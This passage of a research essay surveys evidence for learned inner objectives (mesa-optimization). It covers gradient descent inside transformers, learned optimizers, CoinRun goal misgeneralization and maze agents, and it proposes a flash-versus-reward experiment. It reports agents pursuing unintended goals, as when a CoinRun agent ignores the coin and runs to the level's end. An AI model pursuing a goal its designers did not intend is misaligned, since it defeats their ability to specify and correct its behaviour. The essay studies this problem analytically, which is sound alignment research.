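Mikulik and colleagues found an algorithm for tracking evidence and no separate objective. The optimal agents maximize reward by construction, so a network that matches them shows no sign of a different objective. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) similarly concludes that the memory of these agents holds beliefs about the current task. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares RL²'s internal states with ideal beliefs in tasks where the agent sees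 only part of the situation, but an agent could hold such beliefs without having a goal.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

One team does name an inner objective. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, each item was a fixed matrix times the previous item, plus noise, and every sequence had a new matrix. The team's hypothesis was that the transformer fits its own matrix Φ as it reads, by gradient descent on

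$$L_t(\Phi)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\|s_{i+1}-\Phi s_i\|^2,$$

the squared error of Φ on the items so far.

The sequence 1, 2, 4 illustrates this with single numbers in place of vectors. Starting from Φ = 0, the gradient is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. A step of size 0.1 gives Φ = 1, which predicts 4 as the next item. The next two steps raise the prediction to 6 and then 7, approaching the best answer, 8. A simplified attention layer can compute the first step's prediction directly. It multiplies each earlier item by the current one, uses each product to weight the item that followed the earlier one, adds up the weighted items, and multiplies the sum by the step size: 0.1 × (4 × 2 + 8 × 4) = 4.

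After training, single-layer networks with this simplified attention matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In ordinary seven-layer transformers, prediction error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of a faster version of gradient descent. The next item was also easier to decode from the activity of deeper layers, as expected if the network optimizes gradually.

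The inner objective here is the squared error of next-item prediction, which is also the training objective. Von Oswald and colleagues found the closest thing to a mismatch when they gave the trained transformers a different problem, with inputs and answers laid out in one sequence. The transformers improved as they saw more examples, but they also used each answer to predict the next input, although the two were unrelated.

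For example, suppose every answer is twice its input and the prompt is 1, 2, 3, 6, 2. The right prediction is 4. The method that fits every neighbouring pair also includes 2 → 3 and 6 → 2, so it estimates Φ = 38/50 = 0.76 and predicts 1.52. An ordinary least-squares program that made the same mistake had an error curve similar to the transformers'. Adding a trained separator after each answer considerably improved the transformers' predictions.

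This comes closer to passing the consistency test than anything in the slot-machine work, because the errors follow from one identifiable objective. But that objective is still next-item prediction, which the learner was trained to do, applied to a prompt where the user wanted something narrower. The errors therefore don't show that the inner objective differs from the training objective.

The evidence also lacks a test that gives the network a new objective and checks whether its predictions follow. The team blended trained weights with a much simpler formula and found little loss of accuracy, which is good evidence for the algorithm. But it isn't clear what changing the objective would alter in a single layer, because the objective is only implicit in which numbers the layer multiplies together.

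Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that the account applies to real language models. They mainly criticize earlier papers, including one by von Oswald's team, that trained transformers explicitly to learn from examples or built the weights by hand. One hand-built design needs more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, far more than in LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Another model, GPT-J, kept its ability to learn from examples while its weights continued to change, so the ability can't depend on one exact set of weights. In LLaMA-7B, learning from examples in the prompt changed the model's outputs differently from fine-tuning by gradient descent.

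Shen and colleagues also argue against the equivalence on the grounds that language models are sensitive to the order of their examples, while gradient descent on a whole batch is not. This argument is weaker against the later account, since reordering the examples changes which false pairs arise. For example, when the prompt is reordered to 3, 6, 1, 2, 2, the method above predicts 1.2 instead of 1.52. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis, and von Oswald and colleagues agree that their own finding needs testing outside artificial data.

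Researchers have since found reinforcement learning algorithms in transformers too. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained to estimate future reward could learn a temporal difference method, which corrects each estimate using the next reward and the next estimate. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports internal features in a Llama language model that track the size of this correction.

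*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) trains a transformer only on random tasks, freezes its weights, and tests it in a three-by-three grid with a goal in one corner and a cliff in the middle. After 100 updates in its memory, the transformer reached the goal in an average of 4.56 steps, the same as SARSA, the hand-designed algorithm it had learned to imitate. The optimum was 4.50 steps, and random moves took 52.84. The transformer had learned a method that works in unfamiliar conditions, but that method optimizes the reward the grid supplies, so the result is again evidence of a learned algorithm rather than of an objective of the transformer's own.

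### What learned optimizers contain

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues trained a separate recurrent optimizer for each of four small problems, ranging from linear regression to classifying handwritten digits. They then plotted each optimizer's update against the gradient. For plain gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the ends of the line. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and a change in the learning rate tilts it.

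The learned optimizers did all of these things. As training settled, their memory settled too, and near that resting point it behaved approximately like a set of momentum terms,

$$v_j\leftarrow\beta_jv_j+\alpha_jg+\text{constant},$$

where g is the gradient, β_j sets how slowly term j forgets past gradients, and α_j is its learning rate. In the optimizer that the team describes in most detail, a single term did most of the work. The team also found learning-rate schedules and some new ways of adapting the rate.

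The optimizer learned an algorithm, but it had little capacity to learn an objective. It handles each weight separately and receives only that weight's gradient. It never receives the loss, so it can't compare one outcome with another.

The learned optimizer's behavior reflects its meta-objective, the average loss over the run. On linear regression, a tuned momentum method kept lowering the loss late in training, but the learned optimizer had a better average because its early losses were lower. The outer loop rewards early progress, which is enough to explain this result.

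### The agent that ignores the coin

The standard example of a competent agent with the wrong goal comes from ordinary training, with no designed outer loop. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The network had no memory and did not learn during the test.

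Agents that ignore the coin often run into it by accident, so the raw success rate can mislead. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A comparison agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall by making the wall passable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which suggests that it had learned to move right. The critic, a second component of their training method that estimates future reward, gave its highest values at the wall, and the coin did not affect them. The two components had thus learned different substitutes for the intended goal, which makes it harder to speak of the system as having a single objective.

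The CoinRun agent passes the competence test and does well on consistency, but a habit of moving right would explain the results just as well as a represented goal would. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

More varied training largely fixes the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

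An outer loop can also help by choosing the training levels. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end then loses at most 0.1% of the reward on average, so ordinary training hardly penalizes it. But its worst-case regret is very high, because it could lose all the reward in that one level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that methods that select high-regret levels were more robust to goal misgeneralization than random selection, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

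Intervention has had some success in ordinary agents. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that moves a mouse through mazes containing cheese. The researchers found 11 internal channels that track where the cheese is, and could steer the mouse to a different target by changing a single activation. This is the closest any of these systems comes to passing the intervention test. But if a channel records the cheese's position, changing it may change where the network registers the cheese without changing the goal of reaching it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that altering the memory of an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles made it form and carry out worse plans. This is good evidence that the agent has an internal plan, but a plan can change while the objective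 stays the same.

The best recent evidence on consistency is also from ordinary agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour in a maze, and often retrained them on a second object. They then tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects and gave every object a score for each agent, such that

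$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}.$$

If A's score is one point higher, the agent goes to A about 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the others. The training did not require such orderly preferences. Features that an agent had learned to seek in the first stage also kept some of their value after the second. But these agents learned only through changes to their weights, and the scores describe their choices without showing whether they have a goal inside them.

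A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no clear case of a meta-trained or in-context reinforcement learner that competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend, though one may exist. The known examples of such goals come from ordinary agents, and studies of meta-trained agents have found algorithms and beliefs instead.

### An experiment that would settle it

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes two experiments that Hubinger proposed in 2019. One gives an agent its previous reward as an input, then changes the reward to see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. The other trains an agent in a setting where several objectives would work equally well, then tests it where they conflict. Meta-trained agents suit both experiments because they already receive their rewards as inputs.

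A combined version could use small mazes with four objects. In each new maze, the researchers pick one object at random to give a reward, so the agent has to explore, find it and keep going back. During meta-training, the rewarding object also flashes when the agent touches it, and no other object does. An agent that seeks flashes therefore earns the same score as one that seeks rewards. The researchers then freeze the weights and build mazes in which one object gives the reward and another flashes.

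An agent that returns to the rewarded object has learned what its designers wanted, and one that wanders has merely transferred badly. The interesting result would be an agent that explores efficiently, finds out which object flashes, and keeps returning to it without reward. The flashing object changes from maze to maze, so a habit of heading for one place or colour couldn't produce this behaviour. A false belief would also be a poor explanation, because the agent's inputs would show that the flashes brought no reward. With four objects, an agent that ignored both the flashes and the reward would choose the flashing object about a quarter of the time, so the researchers would have to compare their results with that rate. They could also block the usual route to see whether the agent finds another way to the same object.

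Researchers would first use one group of mazes to look for an internal quantity that sets how much weight the agent gives a flash relative to a reward. They would then reduce that quantity in mazes the agent had not seen. If it represents the objective, the agent should explore as well as before but settle on the rewarded object, and keep doing so in later mazes after each memory reset. For comparison, they could change the agent's record of which object flashed, which should send it to the wrong object in the current maze but leave it seeking flashes in the next. Random changes of the same size should only make the agent less competent.

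The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several independently trained agents, because seeking flashes and seeking rewards score equally well in training, and different runs may produce agents that seek different things. If the agents competently sought flashes but no intervention redirected them, the researchers would have reproduced the CoinRun result in meta-trained agents, but they still wouldn't know whether the agents had an inner objective.
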